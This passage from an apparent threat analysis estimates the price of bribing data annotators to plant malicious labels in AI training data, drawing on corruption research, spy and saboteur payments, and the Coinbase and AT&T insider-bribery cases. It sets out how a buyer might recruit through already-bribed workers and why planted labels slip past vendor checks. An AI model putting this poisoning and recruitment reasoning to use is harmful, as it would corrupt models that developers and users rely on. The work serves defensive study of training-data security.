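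The effect of wages depended on how intense the auditing was. Hospitals that paid their purchasing managers more didn't get lower prices while auditing was at its most intense, but when it eased to a moderate level, a 10 percent higher wage went with prices at least 2 percent lower. Before the crackdown, wages seem to have made no difference. *Pay for honesty?* (2008), a briefing from the anti-corruption research centre U4, reports that purchasing managers at 33 hospitals earned an average of $1,295 a month, about $375 more than they could have made elsewhere. Nobody fired, disciplined or investigated any of them while the city was collecting data that showed large overpayments.

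Wages had no effect when auditing was strongest because raising the bribe price makes no difference once it exceeds what a buyer would pay. In the formula, each extra dollar of rent still adds more to the bribe price as detection improves. Suppose a supplier would offer a manager at most $1,000, and the manager expects to stay for two years. The rent of $375 a month is then worth $9,000.

| Detection probability | Bribe price now | Bribe price after a 20 percent raise | Does the raise stop the deal? |
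|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | $0 | No, the manager still accepts |
| 10 percent | $900 | About $1,520 | Yes |
| 50 percent | $4,500 | About $7,610 | No, the manager was already refusing |

The salary and rent are real averages, but the detection probabilities, the two-year stay, the supplier's limit and the raise are invented. The first row applies to a vendor that raises annotators' pay but cannot recognise planted labels.

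Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis (2025), in *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?*, compared 90 Hong Kong government departments between 1974 and 2019, using 41,540 complaints and 933 convictions. A 10 percent rise in a department's average salary was associated with 10 to 18 percent fewer convictions and 4 to 5 percent less bribe money within three years. The relationship disappeared around 1997, when Britain returned Hong Kong to China and the public doubted that anti-corruption enforcement would continue. It returned once people saw that enforcement hadn't changed. This suggests that higher pay reduces corruption only while officials believe they might be caught. However, some of the fall in convictions may reflect better-paid officials hiding corruption more skilfully, since convictions include only the corruption that investigators find.

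Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2002), in *Bureaucratic Corruption and the Rate of Temptation*, compared civil-service pay with manufacturing wages in developing countries and found modestly less corruption where officials earned relatively more. As Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin (2023) summarise the result in *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, paying officials double the average private wage was associated with a drop of half a point on a corruption scale from 0 to 6. Eliminating corruption through pay alone would require paying officials three to seven times the manufacturing wage.

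Even that estimate may be too optimistic, because corruption could be causing the low pay. Corrupt governments often have weak budgets and so pay badly. Some may also keep salaries low because they assume their officials make enough from bribes.

In Ghana, a large raise seems to have made police corruption worse. The government doubled police salaries in July 2010, partly to stop officers from taking bribes on the roads. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang used records in which truck drivers noted every payment and delay between the port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The records covered 2,147 trucks and more than 47,000 stops. They compared the police with Ghanaian customs officers and officials in Burkina Faso, who didn't get the raise.

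After the raise, police spent 19 percent more time at each stop arguing for a bribe, and the average bribe grew by about a quarter, or roughly 25 cents. They also let 19 percent of trucks go without paying, up from 10 percent. But they stopped trucks more often, so the number of bribes per trip stayed about the same.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the raise changed what officers expected to earn. They got the idea from a taxi driver in Accra, who said the police had become "more important" people and now needed the income to match. Their result has weaknesses, since police bribes may have been following a different trend from customs bribes before the raise, and the data cover only trucks whose papers were in order. But when they ran the same test as if the raise had happened a year earlier, they found no effect, which makes a seasonal pattern an unlikely explanation.

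The Ghanaian result only partly contradicts the formula. The formula predicts larger bribes, as observed, because a better-paid official has more to lose and should demand more. It also predicts fewer bribes, but the evidence goes against this. The government hadn't increased enforcement along with pay, so officers may have thought they were unlikely to lose their jobs. In that case the formula predicts no change, and something else, such as higher expectations, must explain the extra effort.

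### Why the results differ

Differences in enforcement explain much of the disagreement. Higher pay reduced corruption in Hong Kong while people trusted the enforcement, and in Buenos Aires during moderate auditing. It had no effect in Buenos Aires when managers faced no consequences, and in Ghana it increased corruption. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the studies measure different things, including prices, convictions, drivers' notes and experts' impressions of whole countries.

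Pay inequality might also matter. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found that raising public-sector wages was associated with less corruption in countries where officials earned similar amounts, but could be associated with more where their pay varied widely. This is a correlation across countries and has not been shown to be causal. If it also held for annotation, it would be a problem, because one platform offers lawyers, doctors and financiers a median of $300 an hour and another offers them $12.

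Pay cuts have more consistent effects than raises. In addition to the evidence from Romanian schools, Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues cite research suggesting that Ukrainian public employees used bribes to make up for earning less than private-sector workers. A vendor that lowers its rates halfway through a project may therefore face a greater risk of bribery than one whose rates were always low.

These studies are about officials, and differences between their jobs and annotation weaken the effect of a raise on annotators. An official may expect to stay for years. An extra $50 a month is worth $3,000 to someone with five years left, before discounting, but only $75 to an annotator halfway through a three-month contract. An annotator on piece rates also can't be sure of getting the extra money, because a higher rate per task raises income only when tasks are available.

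Annotators also have less power to demand bribes than the police in Ghana, who can stop a truck and demand money several times a day. An annotator has to wait for a stranger to make an offer, so the finding that better-paid police pushed harder for bribes probably has little bearing on annotators. The exam graders in Armantier and Boly's experiment are a closer match because they received one unexpected offer while doing paid marking, and higher pay made them less likely to accept it.

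### Grievance and loyalty

Pay might also affect honesty through resentment. According to the fair-wage theory of corruption, people take only enough in bribes to bring their income up to what they think they deserve, rather than as much as they can. Van Rijckeghem and Weder (1997), in *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation*, argue that officials who feel fairly paid may turn down bribes even when accepting would make them better off. They add that the public may tolerate corruption when salaries are unrealistically low.

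This theory matters for annotation because planted labels may be hard to detect. When nobody can recognise them, higher pay does not deter annotators who only weigh gains against risks, but it could still raise the bribe price for those who care about fairness.

Annotators have many grievances. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now an official of the Data Labelers Association, told Koebler that he spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. A speaker at one of the association's events in Nairobi compared data labellers to subjects of the British Imperial East Africa Company. In the American survey, 36 percent of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

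It's much less clear that such grievances make people corrupt. Van Rijckeghem and Weder tested the fair-wage theory against the cost-benefit theory in 1997, but the results were inconclusive. More detection should go with less corruption under the cost-benefit theory, but with more under the fair-wage theory. In Buenos Aires, prices fell when auditing increased, which favours the cost-benefit theory. The purchasing managers there were also earning about 40 percent more than they could have made elsewhere, so underpayment is a poor explanation for the inflated prices.

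Poverty also doesn't show that someone is ready to betray an employer. U4 points out that corruption occurs at every income level. A poor worker may be more tempted by $60 than a rich one, but many poor people would still refuse. Some annotators would have a particular reason to refuse, because a buyer might ask them to help AI spread disinformation, and 74 percent of the American workers were concerned about that.

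Angry annotators have so far mostly complained in public. The Sama workers went to newspapers, and others have sued, formed unions or joined the Data Labelers Association, which has 1,100 members. They want better jobs in the industry, and secretly damaging its products would put those jobs at risk. Their protests are weak evidence that they would take a bribe, though they don't rule out secret cheating.

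Financial worry would be an even worse way to identify suspects because it is so common. Nine in ten of the Kenyan workers were concerned about their future, and 86 percent of the Americans had money trouble.

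## What spies and saboteurs were paid, and why they agreed

Nobody has published the price of a malicious label, but courts and researchers have recorded what many spies and saboteurs received from foreign governments. Like a bribed annotator, these people agreed to do something harmful in secret for an outsider. A few became millionaires, many got nothing, and some recent saboteurs in Europe received a few hundred euros.

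### What American spies earned

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, part of the US Defense Department, keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. Herbig (2017) used it in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* to study 209 people, whom she divided into three groups by when they began. She had payment figures for 172 of them.

| Payment | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
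|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 people | 41 people | 34 people |
| Less than $10,000 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| $1 million or more | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The share of spies who received nothing rose from 35 percent in the first group to 60 percent in the second and 68 percent in the third. Herbig found nobody who began spying in 1990 or later and made $1 million.

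The 94 unpaid spies don't mean that foreign governments rarely pay, because the authorities intercepted 46 of them before they could hand anything over. Many of these attempts came in the 1980s, when young enlisted servicemen tried to sell secrets and usually failed. Another 24 acted from conviction or loyalty to another country and didn't want money. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, let an Israeli official photograph classified documents in his basement for six years. He told the judge he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States.

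Excluding the 46 intercepted spies, 78 of the remaining 126 (62 percent) received something. Of those 78, 28 got less than $10,000 and another 32 got less than $100,000. Nearly all of the people Herbig studied were punished severely. Of those who began spying after 1990, 63 of the 66 whose sentences she knew went to prison, though 28 of them for less than five years.

One of her cases looks a lot like piecework. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who later returned to a government job, wrote 30 papers for a Chinese contact between 1997 and 2008. At $800 to $1,500 a paper, he would have earned between $24,000 and $45,000 in all. Prosecutors said the papers were thinly disguised versions of classified military reports, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

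In the latest group of American spies, 59 percent volunteered, most commonly by contacting a foreign embassy. An annotator who wanted to sell bad labels would have no obvious place to offer them, so the buyer would probably have to approach annotators first. But the buyer might not need to approach every worker personally, since friends and relatives brought in 41 percent of the recruited spies in this group.

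### Money and other motives

Money was the only or main motive for 44 percent of Herbig's first group, 63 percent of the second and 37 percent of the third. In the third group, divided loyalties, Herbig's term for putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, followed at 35 percent. Disgruntlement, usually about treatment at work, was the main motive for 15 percent.

Herbig also counted every motive separately, however minor. Money fell to 28 percent of motives in the latest group, but it was at least part of the motive for 55 percent of the people. The 67 people had 134 motives between them, and 37 of those were money, counted at most once per person. All of these figures depend on judgement, because Herbig's team had to infer motives from public sources, and spies tend to describe themselves favourably after an arrest.

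Intelligence officers traditionally sum up the reasons for spying as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in a CIA journal, explains this scheme and argues that it is no longer useful. Its four motives fit fairly easily into the bribe formula. Money is the bribe itself. Ideology lowers the moral cost of the act, and makes it negative for a true believer. Ego can do the same, because someone who feels overlooked may enjoy being important to a foreign government or getting back at an employer.

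Unlike a bribe, coercion penalizes refusal. Suppose the annotator with $480 of job rent has broken a vendor's rules, and a stranger threatens to report it. Refusing might cost the whole $480. Giving in risks only 5 percent of that, or $24, so a frightened worker might comply for nothing. Coercion seems to be rare. It was the main motive for five people in Herbig's first group and nobody in the later two. Burkett adds that people who spy under threat are often angry and do only enough to avoid punishment.

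Burkett's main complaint is that MICE is too simple. An officer who decides that an agent only wants money may treat a committed person as hired help, and hired help can become unreliable. He gives the example of Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who sold secrets to the CIA in the 1950s. Popov needed money to support both a wife and a mistress, but he also trusted his American contact, who reminded him of his older brother. During the Second World War, the CIA's predecessor ended its advice to recruiters with a warning in capital letters not to try to buy people.

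A stranger who contacts an annotator online has little to offer except money. The formula therefore fits annotators better than it fits someone like Popov, but the buyer also gets little loyalty.

Wilder (2017) argues in *Why Spy Now?* that people turn to spying when they have certain weaknesses of character, such as narcissism or immaturity, run into a personal crisis, such as looming bankruptcy, and see an easy opportunity to escape it by spying. She thinks the internet has mainly changed the opportunity, by making it much easier for would-be spies and their customers to find each other. Many people have some of these traits and never do anything wrong.

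Wilder's theory gives another reason not to treat annotators with money trouble as suspects. Suppose a project has 5,000 workers, one in ten is in a crisis, and one in ten, independently, has the kind of character she describes. About 50 people would have both, which is plenty for a buyer. But a vendor that investigated everyone in a crisis would investigate 500 people, and even if Wilder is right, about 450 of them would pose no special risk.

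Buyers can also make a bribe seem less wrong by lying about who they are. The middleman who paid Fondren also paid Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, and told both men that their information was going to Taiwan, a friendly government, when it was going to China. Herbig thinks Bergersen believed this and doubts that Fondren did. An annotator might find it even harder to check such a story. If someone claims to be a market researcher who wants a chatbot to be kinder about a brand of shoes, the annotator may see no serious harm in agreeing.

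### A sailor and a CIA officer

Jinchao Wei maintained machinery on the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship based in San Diego. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*, a Chinese intelligence officer contacted him on social media in February 2022, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. Eight days later, Wei told a friend in the Navy that this person would pay him $500 and that it was quite obviously espionage. The friend suggested deleting the contact, but Wei began spying the next day.

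Over 18 months, he sent photographs of his ship, about 60 technical manuals and the locations of other ships. He received just over $12,000, or about $670 a month. In January 2026, when he was 25, a federal court sentenced him to 200 months in prison.

Wei knew what he was doing and understood the risks. The Navy had recently trained him to recognise foreign recruiters, and he had looked up the case of another sailor convicted of espionage. Suppose that each month in prison was only as bad for him as losing $3,000. His 200-month sentence would then have been as bad as losing $600,000, so $12,000 would have been worth taking only if he thought the chance of conviction was below 2 percent. He may have been that confident, or he may never have compared the two. Either way, he accepted a low price despite the threat of a very long sentence.

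Deleting the contact, as his friend did, protects the person who received the offer but doesn't warn anyone else. An annotator who turns down a bribe might also just block the sender, especially if the vendor provides no easy way to report the offer.

Aldrich Ames led the CIA's counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations and was paid less than $70,000 a year, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). His divorce left him owing his first wife $12,600 in instalments, on top of $33,350 in credit-card and other debts. In April 1985, he offered the Soviet embassy information he considered worthless and asked for $50,000, about $4,000 more than he owed. He later said his situation had not been truly desperate.

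Ames planned to take the KGB's money only once. But four weeks after the KGB paid him, he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's top sources on the Soviet Union. The Senate committee found that the KGB hadn't prompted him or promised him more money. But Burkett quotes a memoir by a KGB officer, who says he asked for the names so that he could protect Ames from exposure. Ames told the committee's chairman that he was still puzzled by what he had done. He remembered feeling that he had crossed a line and could never step back, and he knew he could have as much money as he wanted. He may have received about $2.5 million in total, 50 times what he first asked for.

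That is also about 200 times what Wei received, though their salaries differed by far less. Most of the difference in payment probably comes from what they had to sell. Ames's betrayal led to the near-collapse of the CIA's Soviet operations and the deaths of several people, while Wei sold manuals and photographs. So a large payment doesn't show that the seller would have refused a small one. An annotator who rates a few hundred answers is more like Wei, though someone who writes the rules for grading thousands of answers could ask for more.

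Large payments can leave visible traces. Ames bought a Jaguar and a $540,000 house in cash, and the CIA still took nine years to catch him. A vendor couldn't expect to notice that an annotator had an extra $400.

The Senate committee also describes Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA trained for a posting in Moscow and then abruptly dismissed in 1983. He grew bitter and betrayed several operations to the KGB in revenge. He no longer had the job to lose, but he still knew the secrets. A dismissed annotator is less dangerous in this respect, because annotators can't submit labels once they lose the ability to log in.

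### Saboteurs hired online

Unlike Wei and Ames, most of the people who have recently carried out sabotage for Russia in Europe did not have positions of trust. Officials and researchers often call them disposable agents, meaning people a foreign service recruits online, usually for money, to do one or a few tasks. Their work ranges from spraying graffiti and photographing railways to burning down warehouses.

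In January 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, which describes what saboteurs were paid. The paper draws on a workshop in Warsaw for police, researchers and investigative journalists. Recruiters offered as little as a few dollars to spray graffiti, $400 to put up a camera, and as much as $10,000 to kill someone. A Canadian teenager, Laken Pavan, received about $600 in Bitcoin for scouting in Poland. Three saboteurs working for Russian military intelligence got about $1,000 each.

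These are small sums for serious crimes, though $400 would be about two months' earnings for one of the Kenyan men in WageIndicator's survey. RUSI partly blames weak penalties. Prosecutors often charge a recruit only with arson or vandalism, not with taking part in a foreign sabotage campaign, so the punishment does little to deter others. In the formula, this makes F, the expected legal penalty, low.

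Some recruits get even less than they agreed to. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 had been promised €10,000 and received a used car. Several workshop participants said that saboteurs are often never paid. Lists of offers therefore exaggerate what sabotage costs Russia. If recruiters promise people $400 each but pay only half of them, the average cost is $200 per recruit. Recruits who know this would probably ask for more, but first-time recruits may not know it.

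One participant said that recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they pay recruits in Western Europe. The upper limits calculated earlier for annotators' bribe prices differ by a similar ratio, at $60 for a Kenyan man and about $570 for the median American worker. The match could be a coincidence, and one participant's estimate is weak evidence. But if buyers adjust their offers to local earnings, the same budget would bribe many more annotators in Nairobi than in Ohio.

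Other evidence also suggests that money attracts most recruits. A former Polish intelligence officer told RUSI that it was the main driver in about 95 percent of Polish cases. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by the terrorism research foundation ICCT, looks at 172 perpetrators and also finds that money was the most important motive. About half travelled to the country they attacked, and most of those received only a few hundred euros.

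ICCT identified 26 people who clearly supported the Kremlin, and they were often paid several thousand euros. ICCT attributes this to believers' willingness to carry out more sophisticated attacks, which were worth more to Russia. The payments can still fit the formula, in which believers should accept less because their moral cost is low or negative. Their minimum price may well have been low, but like Ames they received much more than the minimum.

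Sources disagree about whether these agents are disposable. Euronews (2025) reports that their operators rarely use them again after a mission. An opinion article, The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), argues that calling them disposable misunderstands Russian methods. Soviet services also took on untrained people for simple tasks, hoping that some would become productive long-term agents, though many failed.

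The best data support the second view. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) studied 145 agents and found that more than a third took part in several operations and more than a quarter worked in several countries. An earlier version, *Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025), covered 127 people and also found frequent reuse. The article appeared in May 2026 under a new title, *Russia's low-level agents*.

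The true share of repeat agents could be lower, because people who do more jobs have more chances to be found out. Suppose 500 agents do one job each and 100 do three, and each job has a one-in-five chance of leaving evidence that later identifies the agent. Investigators would identify about 100 of the first group and 49 of the second. A third of the known agents would be repeat agents, compared with a sixth of all agents. The known share is also biased in the other direction, because an arrest after the first job prevents a second one, and investigators may not connect an agent to everything he did.

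A buyer who goes back to somebody who has already done one job avoids the risk of approaching strangers. ICCT found that recruiters often began with simple tasks for very small amounts, then increased both the difficulty and the pay. Wei's handler also made increasingly generous offers as Wei supplied more sensitive material. A buyer of malicious labels would have the same reason to return to a willing annotator. The prospect of further payments would make the buyer's promises more believable and give the annotator a reason to avoid getting caught.

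### How far annotators resemble them

These studies all cover only known cases. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more American spies who were never discovered or whose cases never became public. Many of them probably spied competently and got paid, so her figures likely exaggerate how often spying ends in failure.

These cases also leave out people who refused. Nobody knows how many sailors ignored a message like the one Wei received, or how many Ukrainian refugees turned down $400. The payments therefore show only what some willing people accepted. We can't conclude from Wei's case that a typical sailor would sell secrets for $12,000, or that a typical annotator would sell labels for less.

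Mislabeling data also seems less serious than sabotage. Burning a warehouse can kill someone and usually leads to a police investigation. Preferring the worse of two chatbot answers does no visible harm, and the worker may never learn how it affected the model. Most annotators should therefore have fewer moral qualms and face a lower expected legal penalty. If a few hundred euros can persuade somebody to travel abroad and commit a crime, the most willing annotators might well accept less.

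On the other hand, annotators have a job to lose. The largest group in ICCT's data is people from the former Soviet Union living elsewhere in Europe, most of them in precarious circumstances and often unemployed or in debt. Those who are unemployed have no job rent to lose. In the earlier example, the threat of dismissal added only $24 to the annotator's price when detection was unlikely, too little to affect the comparison much. But at a 50 percent detection probability it added $240, about as much as some travelling saboteurs earned for an entire job.

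Bribed annotators would also need fewer accomplices, since each could work alone at home. About 90 percent of the perpetrators ICCT studied acted with at least one other person, and each extra person can make a mistake or talk to the police. If each member of a group of five has a 5 percent chance of giving the others away, the group has a 23 percent chance of exposure. A buyer who needed many annotators would face a similar problem if the annotators knew about one another.

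A buyer gets less certain results from malicious labels than from sabotage or spying. Anyone can see that a warehouse has burned down, and a spy's customer can read the stolen manual. Even a failed attack can be useful to Russia, according to RUSI, because it spreads fear and occupies the police. A failed attempt to plant labels achieves nothing, and the buyer might not learn for months whether an attempt has worked. This could be one reason there are many known cases of governments hiring arsonists and none of governments bribing annotators. It also limits what a sensible buyer would pay, however little the worker would accept.

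People hired remotely often do the job badly. In September 2024, Russian military intelligence sent two men from Spain to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplied Ukraine's army, and they failed to set it alight. It was the second failed attempt on the company that month. A bribed annotator's failure could be harder to notice, because they could take the money and label honestly. If half of them did this, a buyer who paid each worker $400 in advance would spend $800 for every one who planted malicious labels, and wouldn't know which workers had done so.

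## Bribery of outsourced and technology company staff

The bribery of customer support agents for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is in most respects the closest known parallel to bribing annotators. The agents worked for an outsourcing company in a low-wage country, spent their days looking at a foreign client's data, and took money from strangers. One difference is that the criminals who bribed them knew immediately whether they had got what they paid for, because they could see whether a photograph of a customer's account showed a name and a balance.

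### The Coinbase case

Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, connected the theft to TaskUs, a Texas company that had supplied Coinbase with support staff since 2017. TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month, according to an unnamed person familiar with their wages. White, who writes a newsletter, puts the pay of Coinbase's overseas support agents lower, at less than $5,000 a year, or under $420 a month.

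Coinbase admitted in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) that criminals had bribed a small group of agents to copy customer data. The agents handed over names, addresses, pictures of identity documents, account balances and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. The agents had no access to passwords, so the criminals posed as Coinbase staff and talked customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. The criminals obtained data on more than 69,000 customers, though Coinbase didn't say how many lost money.

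On 11 May 2025, someone emailed Coinbase claiming to have the data and demanding $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused, announced the theft four days later, and offered the same $20 million as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It promised to reimburse customers who had fallen for the trick, and said it had fired the agents involved and referred them to the police.

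Coinbase estimated that all this would cost between $180 million and $400 million, so the widely quoted $400 million is the top of the range. The company paid $311.2 million in cash in 2025 for reimbursements and direct legal costs, according to its annual report, as reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026).

Coinbase and TaskUs each say they caught the agents. Coinbase said in a regulatory filing, quoted by the law firm Milberg (2025), that it used its own security monitoring to detect support staff opening records they didn't need for their work. TaskUs said it identified two people who stole data, dismissed them and immediately told Coinbase. Both accounts could be true. Customers learned of the theft much later. Ruffalo (2025), in *Award of Arbitrator*, found that TaskUs had told Coinbase in January 2025, four months before the public announcement.

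Also in January, TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in the Indian city of Indore. Customers who are suing TaskUs say it laid them off because the bribery had spread too far for the company to tell who was involved. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes their amended complaint, which relies partly on a former TaskUs employee. The customers allege that one worker began selling data in September 2024, three months before the date Coinbase has given, and that this worker and an accomplice then recruited colleagues. Team leaders and operations managers allegedly joined in.

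TaskUs calls these allegations "entirely without merit" and says it found only two employees who stole customer data. It also says some of Coinbase's own employees were involved, but hasn't given details.

The bribery may have started even earlier. Ruffalo, the arbitrator in a claim by a customer who lost $328,665 in January 2024, concluded that a TaskUs contractor had sold the customer's details to a criminal. The total award, reported in MDF Law's *Coinbase Ordered to Pay $618,000 After Cyberattack Linked to Data Breach*, included legal fees. The finding is weaker evidence than a criminal conviction would be, because the arbitration was private and Coinbase, which had never investigated the loss, had little evidence to contest the customer's account.

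On 26 December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former customer service agent, writing "Another one down and more still to come" (quoted in The Week, 2025). The American lawsuits have moved slowly. A federal court in New York is handling most of the customers' cases together, and its judge expects TaskUs to be a "major participant", according to *Coinbase Vendor Called 'Major' Cog In 'Insider Bribery' MDL* (Brush, 2025). In February 2026, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent the court another case, from a man who says thieves took about $400,000 from his account (*Transfer Order*). Coinbase had not yet filed its request to move the customers' claims to arbitration at that point, so the court was still far from deciding how many agents had taken bribes.

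If TaskUs's number is right, it laid off more than a hundred people for each thief it found. Mass layoffs, like mistaken dismissals, can weaken the deterrent for annotators. The annotator in the earlier example has $480 of job rent and a 5 percent chance of getting caught. Suppose there is also a 50 percent chance that the vendor dismisses the whole team because of somebody else's bribe. An honest annotator then has a 50 percent chance of losing the job, and a bribed one has a 52.5 percent chance. Taking the bribe adds only 2.5 percentage points of risk, so the bribe price falls from $24 to $12. Workers who might all lose their jobs have more reason to watch one another, but also a reason not to report what they see.

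### What a photograph was worth

According to the customers' complaint, the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of an account. At the reported wages, three or four photographs would earn an agent more than a month's pay.

The complaint's other figures make a price of $200 per photograph look doubtful. One worker allegedly took as many as 200 photographs on some days, which would be worth $40,000 a day, or at least 57 months' pay. The same worker's phone allegedly held data on more than 10,000 customers. At one photograph per customer, those would be worth $2 million, which an agent on $700 a month would take about 238 years to earn. Perhaps the criminals paid for only some of the photographs, or usually paid less. The worker may also have been holding photographs taken by colleagues.

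The criminals could have afforded $200 a photograph, though. Buying all 69,000 records at that price would have cost $13.8 million, less than a twentieth of what Coinbase paid out in 2025. The $328,665 stolen from the customer in Ruffalo's case would have bought more than 1,600 photographs. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Charges 21-Year-Old Over Alleged $6 Million Crypto-Asset Scheme* reports that in December 2026 American prosecutors charged a 21-year-old with taking $6 million from more than 50 people by posing as Coinbase support. The case may have nothing to do with the bribed agents, but it gives an idea of how much such a scam can earn. If each victim lost about $100,000, a criminal paying $200 a photograph would break even by fooling one customer in 500.

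At prices like these, the threat of dismissal hardly matters. Suppose an agent earned $600 a month, expected to stay for two years and could find no other work. Losing the job would cost the agent $14,400, and payment for 72 photographs would make up for that even if the agent were certain to be caught. Only fear of prosecution or a guilty conscience could deter such an agent. Without either, and with a 5 percent chance of detection, the formula gives a bribe price of $720, which payment for four photographs would more than cover.

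If the customers' figure is even roughly right, the criminals paid far more than the least a willing agent would have accepted. The payment mostly reflected what the secrets were worth, as it did with the spy Aldrich Ames. A buyer of malicious labels might pay the same kind of worker much less, because the labels are worth less.

### Bribes to better-paid staff

Staff in the United States have taken bribes, as have staff in Indore, where low wages are the obvious explanation. Sergio Garcia, who runs a cryptocurrency investigations company, told Weiss and Roberts that low wages gave agents "an economic reason" to accept. But cases from low-wage countries alone can't show whether low pay makes bribery more likely, because low pay is common to all of them.

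Muhammad Fahd, a Pakistani citizen, bribed workers at an AT&T call centre near Seattle to unlock phones. AT&T sold expensive phones on instalment plans and locked them to its network. The workers used their logins to remove the locks, so customers could switch to a cheaper service before they had finished paying. FOX 13 Seattle's *Man sentenced to 12 years in $200 million phone-fraud scheme* (2021) reports that Fahd found the first worker on Facebook in 2012 and then bribed that worker's colleagues. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* reports that the scheme unlocked nearly 2 million phones and caused more than $200 million in losses.

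According to AP's *Man sentenced to 12 years in $200 million phone-fraud scheme*, three workers received a total of $922,000 from 2012 to 2017, an average of about $307,000 each. These bribes came to less than 50 cents per unlocked phone, while AT&T lost about $100 per phone. Fahd recouped the money by selling unlocks to the public through a website, as The Record describes.

Fahd's first arrangement lasted until April 2013, when AT&T changed its unlocking procedure and the workers he had bribed left or lost their jobs. He then hired a programmer to write malware and bribed another employee to install it, which eventually let him unlock phones from Pakistan. Someone who bribes annotators could face the same setback, because a developer can rewrite its guidelines or move the work to another vendor at any time. In annotation, the closest equivalent to the malware is a bad line in a grading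 checklist, which keeps doing harm without anyone having to cheat again.

In a case involving larger payments, a Saudi official gave a luxury watch and money to a Twitter manager who handled the company's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. A San Francisco jury convicted the manager in 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, and the trial court ordered him to forfeit $242,000.

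The table converts these payments into months of pay. The salaries for AT&T and Twitter are assumptions.

| Who | Payment | Pay | Payment in months of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indore agent, one photograph | $200 (alleged) | $500 to $700 a month (reported) | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Indore agent, 200 photographs | $40,000 (alleged) | $500 to $700 a month (reported) | 57 to 80 |
| AT&T worker, average of three | About $307,000 | $40,000 a year (assumed) | 92 |
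| Twitter manager | $242,000 | $150,000 a year (assumed) | 19 |

Neither a buyer nor anyone trying to protect training data can work out the price of a bribe by multiplying a worker's wage by a fixed number. The Twitter manager probably earned about twenty times as much as an agent in Indore, yet measured in months of each person's own salary, he received less than an agent could allegedly make in one busy day. The payments depended heavily on what each person could deliver, how often, and how much money the buyer could make from it.

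These figures, like those for spies, leave out people who refused. One refusal became public in 2025, when the BBC reporter Joe Tidy wrote about an offer he had turned down. A ransomware gang, which extorts companies by breaking into their computers, had offered him 15 percent and then 25 percent of whatever it could get from the BBC if he let it in through his laptop. His share could have been worth many years' salary. Nobody knows how many support agents in Indore refused bribes, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate even from TaskUs's count of two thieves.

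### What carries over to annotation

Annotators resemble the Indore agents in pay and in distance from the client, and a stranger can contact them about as easily. A buyer of malicious labels can also approach several vendors at once. A person familiar with the Coinbase theft told Weiss and Roberts that the people behind it also targeted other outsourcing companies, in some cases successfully.

A buyer could lower the risk of being reported by recruiting through a worker who has already accepted a bribe, because that worker knows which colleagues are short of money, angry or already cheating in some other way. Fahd's first recruit led to others, and the customers suing TaskUs allege that the same thing happened in Indore. Recruiting this way would work better in an annotation office than on a platform where people work from home and may never learn each other's names.

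Bribed annotators are harder to detect than bribed support agents. Coinbase could see that an agent had opened an account without a reason, because support agents are supposed to look up only the customers they are helping. An annotator who plants a label opens an assigned task, spends the usual time on it and submits an answer that the form allows, and no customer calls to report missing money.

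This ought to make malicious labels cheaper than stolen records. But it also makes them much harder to sell.

### Paying for something the buyer can't see

A buyer of stolen records can pay for them one at a time. The buyer doesn't pay for a blurred or fake photograph, and the worker stops sending photographs if the buyer doesn't pay, so neither side has to trust the other with more than $200. Unlocking phones worked in much the same way, since Fahd's customers would have complained if their phones had stayed locked.

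Someone who buys malicious labels has to take three things on trust. The worker must plant the labels as agreed. Enough of them must then get through the vendor's and developer's checks to reach the training data. Finally, they must change the model in the way the buyer wanted. Call the chances of these d, s and c, where each assumes that the previous step has succeeded, and let V be what the change is worth to the buyer. Then the labels are worth, on average,

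V × d × s × c.

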